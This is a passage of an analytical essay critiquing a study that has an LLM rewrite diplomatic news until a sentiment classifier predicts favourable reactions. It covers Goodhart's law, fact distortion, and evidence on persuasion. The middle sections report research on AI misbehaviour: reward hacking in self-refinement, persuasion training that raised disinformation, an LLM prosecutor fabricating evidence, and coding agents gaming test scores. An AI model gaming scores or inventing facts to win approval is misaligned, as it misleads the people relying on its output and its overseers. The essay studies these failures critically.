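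The control matters because LLMs often change the tone of a text without being asked. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three LLMs revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions changed the meaning only a little, and in various directions. The LLMs' revisions changed it much more, and all in a similar direction, even when the LLMs were told to make minimal edits. The LLM versions contained roughly twice as much positive and negative language. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. An LLM asked to correct only the grammar dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could "truly reap their advantages".

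Other work suggests that LLM rewriting pulls text towards neutral sentiment. In *CLEAR* (2025), argumentative texts that were slightly positive on average tended to become more neutral after an LLM improved them. If the same happens with negative news, it would move articles towards the label that Ouyang counts as a success. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) includes a text that a sentiment analyser scored 0.58 for negative and 0.01 for positive. After an LLM paraphrased it, without being asked for a friendlier version, the negative score fell to 0.08 and the positive score rose to 0.21. This is a single example, but the study found that a substantial number of paraphrases shifted in sentiment while staying close to the original meaning.

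The stance-simulation audit by Zhang and colleagues used paraphrases as a control to separate the effect of added arguments from that of rewording. On their scale from −1 to 1, added arguments raised the average predicted stance by 0.080, while paraphrases lowered it by 0.007. (They report these shifts as 44.8% and −4%, which are percentages of the average starting stance of 0.179, not of a full step from negative to neutral.) They then repeated the procedure with 1,200 conversations about nuclear energy, the keto diet, universal basic income and the SpaceX share offering, checking for each one whether adding arguments moved the prediction further than paraphrasing did. Added arguments again had a clear effect beyond that of rewording.

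Paraphrasing can change individual predictions even when the average change is close to zero, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. When Zhang and colleagues generated the paraphrases again with a different prompt or more randomness, 7% to 8% of the predicted stances changed. Ouyang's loop would keep the favourable changes and continue editing the rest, so a control for it has to count how many predictions change from negative under the same stopping rule.

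Ouyang's single-edit test allows a rough estimate of how much of the success rate comes from rewording alone. Some of the 14 changes have no obvious favourable direction, yet excluding parties from the talks flipped 6.17% of articles and moving the event to another place flipped 9.85%. If these rates mostly reflect the LLM's rewording, five rounds of it would flip between 27% and 40%. The prescribed changes would then account for a considerable part of the 69%. Changing the tone flipped 24.88% in a single edit, well above what rewording seems to achieve. The estimate for rewording may be too low, since excluding parties may itself make a report sound worse and so hide some of the effect of rewording. On the other hand, later rounds would probably succeed less often than the formula assumes, because they work on articles that earlier rounds failed to flip.

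### What happens when a score becomes the target?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. This happens partly because a score reflects both what it should measure and some error, so anyone who selects texts for a high score also selects for errors that raise it.

Suppose editing would improve the public's reaction to 10 out of 100 articles. The proxy detects 8 of these improvements, but also changes its label for 15 of the other 90 articles, where readers would be as annoyed as before. The loop records 23 successes, of which 8 are genuine. The proxy is right about 83 of the 100 articles, but most of the recorded successes are false because the loop counts every change to a favourable label as a success, including the 15 wrong ones.

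When Jung and An simply asked an LLM to choose between headlines, it tended to choose those phrased as questions, even though these attracted fewer clicks. An editor who revised headlines until this model chose them would end up writing more of them as questions and getting fewer clicks.

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting the evaluator's mistakes. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that it can occur without training, when a system selects among finished outputs or revises its prompts. Ouyang's loop is a selection method because it leaves the LLM unchanged and keeps the first version that the classifier labels with the chosen tone.

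*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest in form to the loop. An LLM rewrote 23 college application essays five times each. Another instance of the same LLM graded every version and suggested improvements, and 23 human annotators with a humanities background graded the essays by the same criteria. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the LLM's grades rose and then levelled off, while the human grades stalled and fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the LLM's grades were still too generous, but the human grades improved in the later rounds as well.

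In that experiment, the inflated grades came from a judge that saw the same history of drafts and comments as the writer. A judge that saw each essay on its own gave grades close to the human ones, and when writer and judge saw different amounts of the history, the gap between LLM and human grades was no longer statistically significant. Ouyang's proxy is a separate model that sees one text at a time, and the LLM apparently never learns how its last version scored, so it has little opportunity to learn what affects the proxy's scores. The loop's false successes are therefore more likely to be chance errors by the proxy than the result of the LLM learning to exploit it.

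Optimisation pressure is much stronger when training rewards a model for the audience's response. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small LLMs to win over a simulated audience with sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news articles. Another LLM played the audience of 20 invented people, who chose between two competing messages. The training reinforced the messages that the majority preferred, and one variant also taught the models to predict the audience's reasoning.

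The gains were modest. The largest came from a model called Qwen, whose posts about the news beat those of its untrained version in 57.5% of contests, where 50% would be a draw. During the same training, the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful throughout. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

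El and Zou's results are more mixed than the general trade-off they describe between success and honesty. With the original audience, misbehaviour increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. Both exceptions involved the other model, Llama, whose posts contained less disinformation after training. When El and Zou described the simulated audience only by traits such as age and income, populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims still increased, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average. What a model learns seems to depend a good deal on which simulated audience is used to train it.

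They also tested one model with real people, which Ouyang did not do. In 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to those of the untrained version. The simulated audience had preferred them at almost the same rate. So a gain measured with a proxy can carry over to people, and Goodhart's law doesn't prove that Ouyang's flips are worthless. But product descriptions are very different from diplomatic news, and survey participants choosing between two pitches can't check whether the product really has the silicone case that one pitch mentions.

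A later experiment found a larger effect on honesty. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of historical trials at London's Old Bailey. One LLM acted as a prosecutor who had to argue from a fixed list of evidence, and another acted as a juror who stated how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the rise in that probability. Against a sceptical juror, whose initial probability of convicting was 0.1, training increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of two models. Invented pieces of evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six.

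Logical appeals, fabrication and pressure were all associated with higher probabilities of conviction from the juror, and the reward did not distinguish between them. Wei and colleagues got a better balance when they told the prosecutor which strategies were acceptable and deducted points for the others. Ouyang's loop includes an instruction to keep the core facts but no penalty for breaking it.

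In programming, researchers can measure the real goal directly, so it is easier to see how often scores improve without real progress. An early version of a study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, examined LLM agents that repeatedly revised code to improve an easily computed test score. In 73.8% of the runs on one set of tasks and 46.8% on another, the score improved but performance under more realistic conditions did not. These percentages don't transfer to news texts. But the researchers could not have found them from the test scores alone, and classifier scores are the only evidence for Ouyang's 1,911 successes.

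Ouyang wants officials to learn from the experiment which changes to make, and an unfaithful proxy could do more harm here than in any single article. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) warns that optimising against a simulator that doesn't respond as people do can systematically favour the wrong strategies. If Norland's ministry took the single-edit rates as advice, it would focus on conciliatory statements and handshakes and give little thought to who takes part in the talks. That would be sensible if the public responded as the classifier does, but the classifier is right about 65% of the time, and the rates don't show which of its sensitivities the public shares.

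## Do the edits preserve the facts?

According to Ouyang, the prescribed changes alter an event's "narrative framing while preserving its core facts", and each edit comes with an instruction to keep those facts. But Ouyang doesn't define core facts and reports no check of whether the rewritten articles kept them. The instruction also contradicts many of the edits, which include changes to each of the facts a news report gives: who did what, when, where and how. For example, an LLM that replaces Norland's trade minister with a conciliatory ambassador can't also preserve the fact that the minister led the talks.

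If "core" means only that the talks took place and ended without a deal, a report could name the wrong negotiator and misstate Norland's offer and still pass.

### Wording, emphasis and fact

A change of wording keeps a report's claims the same, a change of emphasis alters which true claims it includes or mentions first, and a change of fact introduces an untrue claim. For a report of a past event, eight of Ouyang's 14 edits almost inevitably change facts. They replace the lead negotiator, make the negotiations more transparent, move the event to another place, or change the timing, the use of sanctions and incentives, the concessions, the proposed agreement, or how public the talks were.

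The other six are harder to place, because an editor could carry out each of them with or without changing the facts.

| Edit | Keeps the facts | Changes the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Change the tone of official statements | The minister "said" something instead of "snapping" it | The minister's quoted words become friendlier |
| Describe the key issues in different terms | A "tariff fight" becomes a "tariff dispute" | A tariff dispute becomes a misunderstanding |
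| Change the main stated objective | The report opens with a second aim that the ministers had also announced | The report gives the talks a new aim |
| Change symbolic gestures | The report mentions a handshake that the first version left out | The report invents a handshake |
| Add stakeholders | The report mentions farmers' groups that took part | The report places them at talks they did not attend |
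| Exclude parties | The report leaves out a party that took part | The report claims that the party stayed away |

Changing the tone, if done honestly, alters the wording of an article. The other edits alter its emphasis, although describing the issues in different terms can alter either one.

An honest edit often requires knowledge that the article doesn't contain. A press officer who was in Geneva may know that the ministers shook hands, but the LLM has only the article and what it learned in training. If the article mentions no handshake, the LLM will probably have to make one up.

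The four edits that flipped more than 20% of articles on their own are all among these six. Much of their success may therefore have come from honest softening, but Ouyang's results don't show which version of each edit the LLM wrote.

Changing one fact also tends to change others. If the original article quotes the trade minister and the LLM replaces the minister with an ambassador, it must either attribute the quotation to someone who never said it or invent a new one.

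### Edits as proposals

The edit list is easiest to defend when the event is still being planned, because there are no facts yet to falsify. Suppose Norland's ministry is preparing for the March meeting. It drafts the announcement it expects to publish, then has the LLM write versions with a different negotiator, a border town as the venue or a wider agenda, each of which is a proposal for the meeting. If the prediction improves when the ambassador leads the team, the ministry can appoint the ambassador, and the announcement will be true when it appears. Here the changes of fact are more useful than the changes of wording, because they correspond to decisions the ministry has to make.

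A similar defence applies to some analysis of past events. When Wachter and colleagues imagined telling a rejected applicant that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan, they were not claiming that the applicant earned that much. In the same way, an analyst can ask in an internal memo whether televised talks would have been better received in Norland. The memo misleads nobody if its readers know that the televised version is hypothetical.

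Even before an event, not every edit can be defended as planning. Norland can choose its own negotiator, but it can't decide whether Sudria will give up its tariffs, so a version with that concession describes something Norland can only hope for. Ouyang also tested the method only on articles about diplomatic events, not on plans.

The defence no longer applies when someone publishes the altered text as news of what happened. Ouyang also offers the framework for events that have already occurred, when the negotiator, the venue and the offers are fixed. The ministry can still choose its words and emphasis, but a report that moves Friday's talks to a border town is false. The LLM has to produce a plausible article of similar length, so readers usually cannot tell a planning scenario from a real news report by the text alone.

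### Changing only the tone

A more cautious user could drop the prescribed changes and ask the LLM only to change the tone. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) tested how well LLMs keep the facts in such rewrites, which they needed to study whether a change of tone misleads fake-news detectors. They told an LLM to rewrite political articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone without changing any facts. An expert in misinformation analysis then compared 30 randomly chosen rewrites, ten for each tone, with their originals and recorded whether any facts had changed.

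All ten neutral rewrites kept the facts. The negative ones did worst, with seven out of ten, and most of their failures were altered quotations. A quotation is a factual claim about what somebody said, and its tone is part of that claim. If Sudria's minister said "We made some progress", a rewrite that has the minister say "We made hardly any progress" is false, even if it matches the mood of the talks. Ouyang's instruction to change the tone of official statements could lead to the same error in the opposite direction.

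The perfect score for neutral rewrites is encouraging for the softening that Ouyang wants, but it comes from only ten articles. An LLM that altered a fact in one article out of five would still get through ten without an error about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Tahmasebi and colleagues say this check guarantees that facts are preserved. That claim is too strong even for the neutral articles, and it is wrong for the negative ones. Their LLM also had an easier task than Ouyang's, because it was not asked to replace a negotiator.

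*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) reports a similar result from a similarly small check. The study used an LLM to rewrite entertainment articles in a style closer to hard news. A manual review of ten rewrites found that nine had kept the key facts well enough. The tenth was a fashion commentary with few facts to check.

### Can a program check the facts?

An expert compared 30 pairs of articles by hand. An expert can't do this for thousands of pairs, so Tahmasebi and colleagues also asked a small LLM with 8 billion parameters whether both versions in each of the 30 pairs presented the same factual information. The LLM and the expert agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66.

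Kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. With pₒ for the observed share of agreement and pₑ for the share expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose the expert finds that 25 of the 30 rewrites kept the facts and 5 did not, while the LLM's figures are 24 and 6, and they agree on 27 articles. (These counts are invented.) The observed agreement is 27/30 = 0.90. If the LLM had distributed its verdicts at random, the two would still have agreed on about 70% of the articles:

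pₑ = (25/30 × 24/30) + (5/30 × 6/30) = 0.70

Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.67. A judge that approved every rewrite would agree with the expert on 25 of the 30 articles, or 83%, but its kappa would be 0 because it would detect no faulty rewrites. Kappa values between 0.61 and 0.80 are commonly described as substantial agreement, but the LLM in this example still misses at least one of the five faulty rewrites and wrongly rejects at least two good ones. Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that their LLM judge needs improvement before it can replace human annotators.

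Human judges also disagree about when a rewrite changes the meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026), four researchers judged LLM rewrites of 282 claims from scientific papers. They considered 81.8% consistent with the original, but their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.25. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, so it can be low even when judges often agree if one answer is much more common than the other. A statistic less sensitive to this imbalance gave 0.71. Wu and colleagues conclude that the four judges agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed.

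Newer LLM judges are more likely to approve a change of meaning when the sentences around it have also been reworded. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one small change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "roughly 1.5 percent" with "exactly 1.5 percent". Four LLMs judged each passage twice, once with only that change and once after one of the four, Gemma 4 31B, had also reworded the surrounding sentences, leaving the changed sentence identical. One judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, approved 12 of 73 passages in the first version and 60 of 77 in the second. The other three also approved more of the reworded passages, by 23 to 35 percentage points. In one case DeepSeek noticed that "often" had become "always" but called the shift minor and approved the passage.

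A short checklist of things to compare, including frequency and certainty, reduced false approvals to at most one for three of the judges, but the fourth still approved 19 of 80. Kaliutau did not test how often the checklist leads judges to reject good paraphrases. These results matter for rewritten news reports because the LLM rewords the whole article, so any changed fact appears among many harmless changes.

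### Changes nobody asked for

An LLM can change a report's meaning in ways its user didn't intend. Kaliutau's rewriting LLM was told to keep every factual claim and qualification, but 20 of the 24 rewrites reviewed showed a possible change of meaning beyond the planted one.

Rewriting is especially likely to change how certain a claim sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five LLMs to paraphrase 397 single-sentence scientific findings or rewrite them as newspaper reports. Another LLM compared the certainty of each finding with that of its rewrite, and its judgements matched the average human judgement better than individual annotators' did. Plain paraphrasing changed the certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases, and newspaper style changed it in 44% to 75%. News versions of the same findings written by people changed it in 23.9% of cases, although those writers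 may have had other information and aims. Most of the models made claims more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain.

These rates are for isolated sentences. When Belem and colleagues gave the LLMs whole academic abstracts, the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims changed, and increases outnumbered decreases by at least three to one. Rewriting a whole abstract is closer to rewriting a news article, though this version of the measure has been checked less against human judgement. Instructions to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the same certainty help, but they are not a reliable safeguard. On average, they reduced the rate for newspaper-style sentences from 64% to 42%.

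A small change in certainty can make a diplomatic news report false. Changing "Sudria may accept lower tariffs" to "Sudria will accept lower tariffs" adds a concession that nobody has made, since Sudria's minister could still refuse in March.

LLMs also change which arguments a text contains. In the essay study by Abdulhai and colleagues, one student favoured self-driving cars after listing several objections, including a learning curve, losses for other industries and situations in which the technology can't make a decision. When an LLM gave the essay a general revision, the only objections left were that the technology was imperfect and needed development and regulation. The revision kept the student's conclusion but changed the emphasis by leaving out most of the case against it.

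In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write essays on whether money leads to happiness. Essays that took no side were 69% more common among participants who relied heavily on an LLM than among those who had no access to one. Participants with access chose how much to use it, so part of the difference may reflect who chose to rely on it. Still, a text can become neutral because it has lost its author's position, and a sentiment score would not distinguish this from fairer wording.

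Summaries show similar effects. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four LLMs summarise 1,000 news interviews from CNN and NPR. The summary had a different sentiment label from the interview in 22% to 26% of cases. Most of these shifts were between neutral and negative, in both directions. The models were small or old by current standards. An LLM assigned the labels, so some shifts may be labelling errors.

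Summarising can also introduce a frame that the source lacks. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examines one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems. It counts a summary as framed if it steers the reader towards one interpretation, for instance through loaded words or by assigning responsibility. About 53% of human-written summaries of political news were framed, and nearly all the larger models had a higher rate. In one case, the human writer reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in burgers and sausages in South Africa, while the system described a country "hit by a growing scandal". Pastorino and Moosavi consider both summaries compatible with the facts. But "growing" is a claim about a trend, so this example is close to the boundary between emphasis and fact.

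### What happens over several edits?

Ouyang's loop can edit an article up to five times, which gives errors a chance to accumulate. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with edits that an LLM should be able to undo. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them again. Any difference from the original counted as an error. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. After four edits, the loss was already between 6% and 11%. The errors were severe but rare, which makes them easy to overlook. These documents were longer than most news articles and the tasks more complicated, so Ouyang's loop may well do less damage.

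Further rounds of rewriting add more distortion to some kinds of text than to others. When Belem and colleagues had LLMs paraphrase their own output five times, most of the change in scientific findings came in the first round, but the change in sentences from radiology reports kept growing. One model had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes a similar gradual distortion in an English news article that an LLM repeatedly translated into Thai and back.

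The loop has another problem, which did not arise in these experiments. It gives the LLM only the latest version of the article, not the original. If the first edit invents the detail that an ambassador led Norland's team, the LLM receives that detail as part of the article in the second round, and the instruction to preserve the core facts applies to it from then on.

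## Would real readers respond as the classifier predicts?

Ouyang didn't test the edited articles on readers, so the closest evidence comes from experiments in which people read other rewritten news, watched government videos or talked to a persuasive chatbot. Ouyang's proxy predicts the sentiment of Reddit comments, but most of these experiments recorded whether readers trusted a text, how it made them feel or whether they changed their opinion on its subject. A change in one doesn't guarantee a change in another. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) notes that people can view a message more positively without changing their attitudes. For example, a reader in Norland may find the softened report of the trade talks fairer and still think the minister failed.

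### Milder words and new frames

*Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) tested whether conservatives trusted opinion headlines from the liberal US broadcaster MSNBC more after an LLM rewrote them, along with the short descriptions below them, at two depths of editing. The study used the ten headlines, out of 20, that a separate group of conservatives had trusted least, which left plenty of room for improvement.

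In the first study, the LLM replaced emotive words with milder ones and kept the rest. In "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate", for example, it changed "attack" to "criticism" and "license" to "permission". Each of 176 conservatives read all ten headlines, seeing either the original or the milder version of each at random. They rated from 1 to 7 how trustworthy each headline was, how far it told the whole story and how open they were to considering its point of view.

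The milder words made no detectable difference to any of these ratings. The estimated effect on trust was 0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.17, which is compatible with a very small improvement at most. Another 100 conservatives did rate the milder versions as less biased, by about four points out of 100, but they saw both versions side by side, whereas news readers normally see only one.

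In the second study, the LLM could restructure sentences and present the issue in a way that conservatives would find fair. In the new version of the same headline, people "viewed" Trump's order as permitting discrimination. This time conservatives' trust rose by 0.37 points. They were also more likely to think the headline told the whole story, and more willing to consider its point of view. Feroz and Kunst included 172 liberals to find out whether the change would put off MSNBC's usual audience. The liberals' trust also rose slightly, by 0.16 points.

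The reframed headline no longer says that the policy licenses discrimination, only that some unnamed people see it that way. When another group of conservatives compared the reframed headlines with the originals, they judged that a factual claim had changed in 38% of comparisons, against 24% for headlines with milder words. The edits that raised trust were therefore also the ones in which readers saw more changes of fact, although the gain remained after Feroz and Kunst controlled for how similar in meaning each pair seemed.

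These results cast doubt on one of Ouyang's main findings. Changing the tone of official statements flipped more predictions than any of the other 13 single edits, yet the first study suggests that readers may hardly respond to a change of tone if the frame stays the same. That study was a harsh test, though, because its LLM could normally make only two replacements per sentence and had to keep the words emotive, while Ouyang's LLM rewords the whole article. American conservatives also have firmer opinions about Trump and civil rights than most people have about farm tariffs, so news of trade talks might be easier to soften.

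But reframing may work less well on articles than on headlines. Feroz and Kunst point out that a headline gives readers nothing else to check the new frame against. They measured trust only immediately after reading and didn't measure beliefs, so a conservative who trusts the reframed headline more may still think the same about Trump's order.

### Simulated readers

A ministry could use an LLM to predict how readers will respond instead of surveying them. Silicon participants are LLM instances given demographic profiles and prompted to answer a survey as people would. Feroz and Kunst created one for each human participant, with the same age, gender, race and scores for media trust and political identity, and gave it the same headlines. The table shows how much each kind of edit changed conservatives' average ratings. Its silicon participants ran on o3-mini, the OpenAI model that also rewrote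 the headlines.

| Rating (7-point scales) | Milder words: people | Milder words: silicon participants | Reframing: people | Reframing: silicon participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.37 | +0.54 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.15 | +0.50 |
| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.34 | −0.96 |

The silicon participants reported improvements with the milder words, but people did not. Feroz and Kunst repeated the test with five other OpenAI models, and all five gave the same false result. For reframing, the silicon participants matched the direction of conservatives' responses but exaggerated the effects, most of all on perceived bias. Three of the six models also wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly to the reframed headlines.

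The models were also wrong about who would respond most. All six predicted that reframing would raise trust most among people who identified strongly with their political side, but political identity made no difference among the human participants. Reframing worked better on people who distrusted the media, perhaps because a fair-sounding headline surprised them. Newer models did no better, and GPT-5 overestimated the most on three of the four ratings.

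Silicon participants have a better record in psychology as a whole. Feroz and Kunst cite Cui, Li and Zhou (2025), who repeated 156 experiments with LLMs in place of people. The LLMs reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which the size of an effect depends on something else, such as the reader's politics, but they generally exaggerated the effects. These rates measure how well LLMs reproduce effects already found in people, and are weaker evidence of how often LLMs predict an effect where none exists. That error occurred with the milder headlines, and it would matter most to a ministry choosing between two drafts.

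Unlike a silicon participant, Ouyang's proxy learned from real comment threads. But those threads don't show how readers' reactions differ between two versions of the same article, so the proxy could easily share the LLMs' mistake and count a milder synonym as an improvement when no reader would notice the change. The proxy also has no information about what readers already know. In Feroz and Kunst's first study, the human participants trusted a headline much more if they had recently seen its topic in the news. Their trust rating rose by 0.87 points for each standard deviation increase in familiarity, compared with 0.03 for the o3-mini participants.

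### Emotional language in a full article

Khatiwada and colleagues tested rewritten versions of a whole news article about emergency managers who no longer counted on help from FEMA, the US disaster agency. LLMs wrote four versions, each with a neutral or highly emotional tone and a balanced or one-sided framing. The researchers recruited 225 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Forty-five people read each version, and another 45 read the original.

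Before readers knew that an LLM was involved, they rated every version almost the same. Average trust was between 5.20 and 5.44 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.38 for the original. The paper's abstract reports that emotional language lowered trust, but in these results average trust was slightly higher for the two emotional versions than for the two neutral ones. The introduction describes the effect of tone as minimal, which is closer to the results. It also says that framing had a larger influence on perceived bias and imbalance, but the balanced and one-sided versions have almost the same averages on both, about 5.1 for bias and 5.4 for imbalance.

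Readers' feelings changed more than their judgements. On a five-point scale, disgust rose from 2.62 for the original to 3.36 for both emotional versions, and anxiety rose from 2.84 to 3.53 for the emotional, one-sided version. An editor can therefore upset readers without losing their trust. The neutral versions showed no sign of calming readers, which is what Ouyang's loop is supposed to do. Their readers reported slightly more anger, disgust, resentment and anxiety than readers of the original, though the differences were too small to be reliable. The original was a news report from a mainstream outlet, so it may have had little emotion to remove.

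This experiment can't rule out small effects on trust. Khatiwada and colleagues chose the sample size to detect medium-sized effects, and each participant rated only one version, while Feroz and Kunst's participants rated ten headlines. Some participants may also not have read carefully. The researchers discarded 115 of the 225 sets of written answers because they were too short, copied, incoherent, off-topic or clearly AI-generated, but kept those participants' ratings. Careless ratings would make real differences harder to detect, and could explain why readers didn't find the one-sided versions more one-sided.

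After the first ratings, Khatiwada and colleagues told readers of the four rewritten versions that an LLM had modified the article, showed them the original and asked them to rate the article again. Trust fell by about 0.26 points on average, although the researchers wrote in their abstract that disclosure modestly improved it. The fall is doubtful, because disclosure had no reliable effect when all three ratings were analysed together. Readers had also just seen the original, so they may have reacted more to the differences between the two texts than to the LLM's involvement.

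*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) isolates the effect of disclosure better. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same message in favour of it, written by the LLM GPT-4o. Some were told that an AI model had written it, some were led to believe that a human expert had, and others were told nothing about the author. The AI label didn't make the message less persuasive. Readers who learn that an LLM wrote the Norland report would therefore not necessarily discount it, though the study's messages argued openly for a policy and weren't presented as news.

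### What happens when the events themselves change?

Reddit users' response to a real diplomatic breakthrough suggests how far their sentiment can move. *How Diplomacy Reshapes Online Discourse* (Shin, Moon and Singhal, 2026) examines the two summits between Donald Trump and the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. The Singapore summit in June 2018 was the first meeting between a sitting US president and a North Korean leader. The Hanoi summit in February 2019 ended without an agreement.

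The researchers collected 29,688 Reddit posts about North Korea, China, Iran and Russia. Other events in those years could also have changed the mood, so they used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in posts about a comparison country from the change in posts about North Korea:

effect = (North Korea after − North Korea before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

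On a scale from −1 to +1, the sentiment of posts about North Korea rose by 0.10 to 0.21 after the Singapore summit, depending on the comparison country, and fell by 0.06 to 0.12 after the Hanoi summit. The 0.21 comes from the comparison with China. North Korea's own average rose by only about 0.10, so roughly half of the 0.21 seems to reflect posts about China becoming more negative during the trade war. After Hanoi, North Korea's average fell by about 0.11, which cancelled the whole gain.

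The shift in framing partly lasted. An LLM classified each post by its main frame, such as military threat or diplomacy. After the Singapore summit, the share of diplomacy posts minus the share of threat posts rose by 28.9 percentage points. After the Hanoi summit it fell by 11.4 points, reversing 39% of the rise (confidence interval 15% to 65%). Shin and colleagues interpret this as a change in how people understood North Korea. But part of it must be a change of subject, because a summit gives people more diplomacy to write about, whatever they think of it.

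Sentiment was a poor indicator of how a post framed North Korea. Posts with a threat frame had an average sentiment of −0.27, and those with a diplomacy frame were also negative on average, at −0.08. Someone who writes that the negotiations are going badly sounds gloomy but still treats North Korea as a negotiating partner. A classifier that measures only tone would miss the change in framing, which lasted longer than the change in sentiment.

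Shin and colleagues also analysed 255,391 comments from the most upvoted threads under these posts. The sentiment of comments, which Ouyang's proxy is meant to predict, changed much less than that of the posts. It rose by 0.04 or 0.05 after Singapore, about a fortieth of the full scale, and even this rise was not distinguishable from no change in the comparison with Iran. Since a historic summit moved the comments so little, rewording an article about an ordinary summit seems unlikely to turn them from negative to neutral. The comparison between the two studies is rough, because monthly averages hide large differences between threads and the studies used different classifiers.

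### The source and the competition

Some experiments have found much larger effects from government messages. In *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues showed people in 19 countries real videos from the Chinese and American governments' foreign media services. The Chinese videos moved the average viewer from slightly preferring the American political model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. They did so by persuading people that the Chinese government delivers growth, stability and competent leadership.

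SCCEI's *Can China Sell the "China Model" to a Global Audience?*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, gives figures from an earlier version of the study with 6,276 participants. In a control group that watched nature videos, 16% preferred China's political model to that of the United States, compared with 54% of people who watched two Chinese government videos. The brief also describes this as a rise of 41%, which doesn't match those percentages. Participants answered straight after watching, so the figures don't show how long the effect lasted.

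A third group watched one Chinese and one American video, and their support for the Chinese model rose by only 6 percentage points. These viewers saw half as much Chinese material, which may explain part of the difference, but the competing message probably explains much of it. Diplomatic news nearly always competes with other accounts. When Norland's ministry publishes its mild account of the talks, Sudria's ministry will publish its own the same day, and some newspapers will report that the talks collapsed. Ouyang's proxy scores each article separately, without accounting for the other coverage readers may see.

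Earlier research reviewed by Khatiwada and colleagues also found that competing frames weaken each other. One-sided framing can change attitudes if it lasts a long time and readers have little motivation to argue back. In one study they review, positive or negative television coverage had more influence on viewers whose political attitudes already matched it. By that logic, the softened report would do more to encourage Norlanders who already want a trade deal than to win over farmers who fear one.

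Readers' responses also depend on who is speaking. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a copy of TikTok and asked more than 8,500 Americans to use it for four minutes. Some feeds contained videos by pro-China influencers, some contained Chinese state media, and others had only unrelated videos. The influencers improved Americans' opinion of China, while the state media made it worse. The researchers had expected both to improve it, as Chinese state videos had in the 19-country experiment.

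The influencers' videos differed from the state media's in content as well as source, so distrust of the state media may not explain the whole difference in results. Incerti and colleagues think both the messenger and the message mattered. Still, the result shows how badly a favourable message can misfire. Ouyang's proxy would miss this risk because it would make the same prediction for the softened report whether the report came from Norland's trade ministry or a newspaper that Sudrians trust.

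Experiments of this kind can also exaggerate effects, because they give people material they might never choose. Incerti and colleagues cite a study by Egami and colleagues, which found that the people whom Chinese state television persuades most are the least likely to watch it. They also cite research by Eady and colleagues, which found no discernible effect on the attitudes or behaviour of Americans who came across a Russian influence operation on Twitter during the 2016 election.

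### Persuasion by LLMs, and how long it lasts

LLMs can write text that changes people's answers in a survey. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared news articles by foreign propagandists with articles by GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, measuring how far American respondents agreed with the main claim of each piece of propaganda. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive. When a person improved the instructions or picked out the best articles, GPT-3's articles were as persuasive as the originals under certain conditions.

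Later models were not necessarily more persuasive than human campaigners. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues compared chatbot conversations with short campaign videos made by people. The 5,267 participants received messages about immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage. The chatbot was not consistently more persuasive than the videos, and it did slightly worse on one of two measures.

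In both experiments, the LLM argued for a position. Ouyang's loop changes how a report describes an event and usually adds no argument, so its effect could be much smaller. Both experiments also showed participants the persuasive material directly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people come across such material in everyday use.

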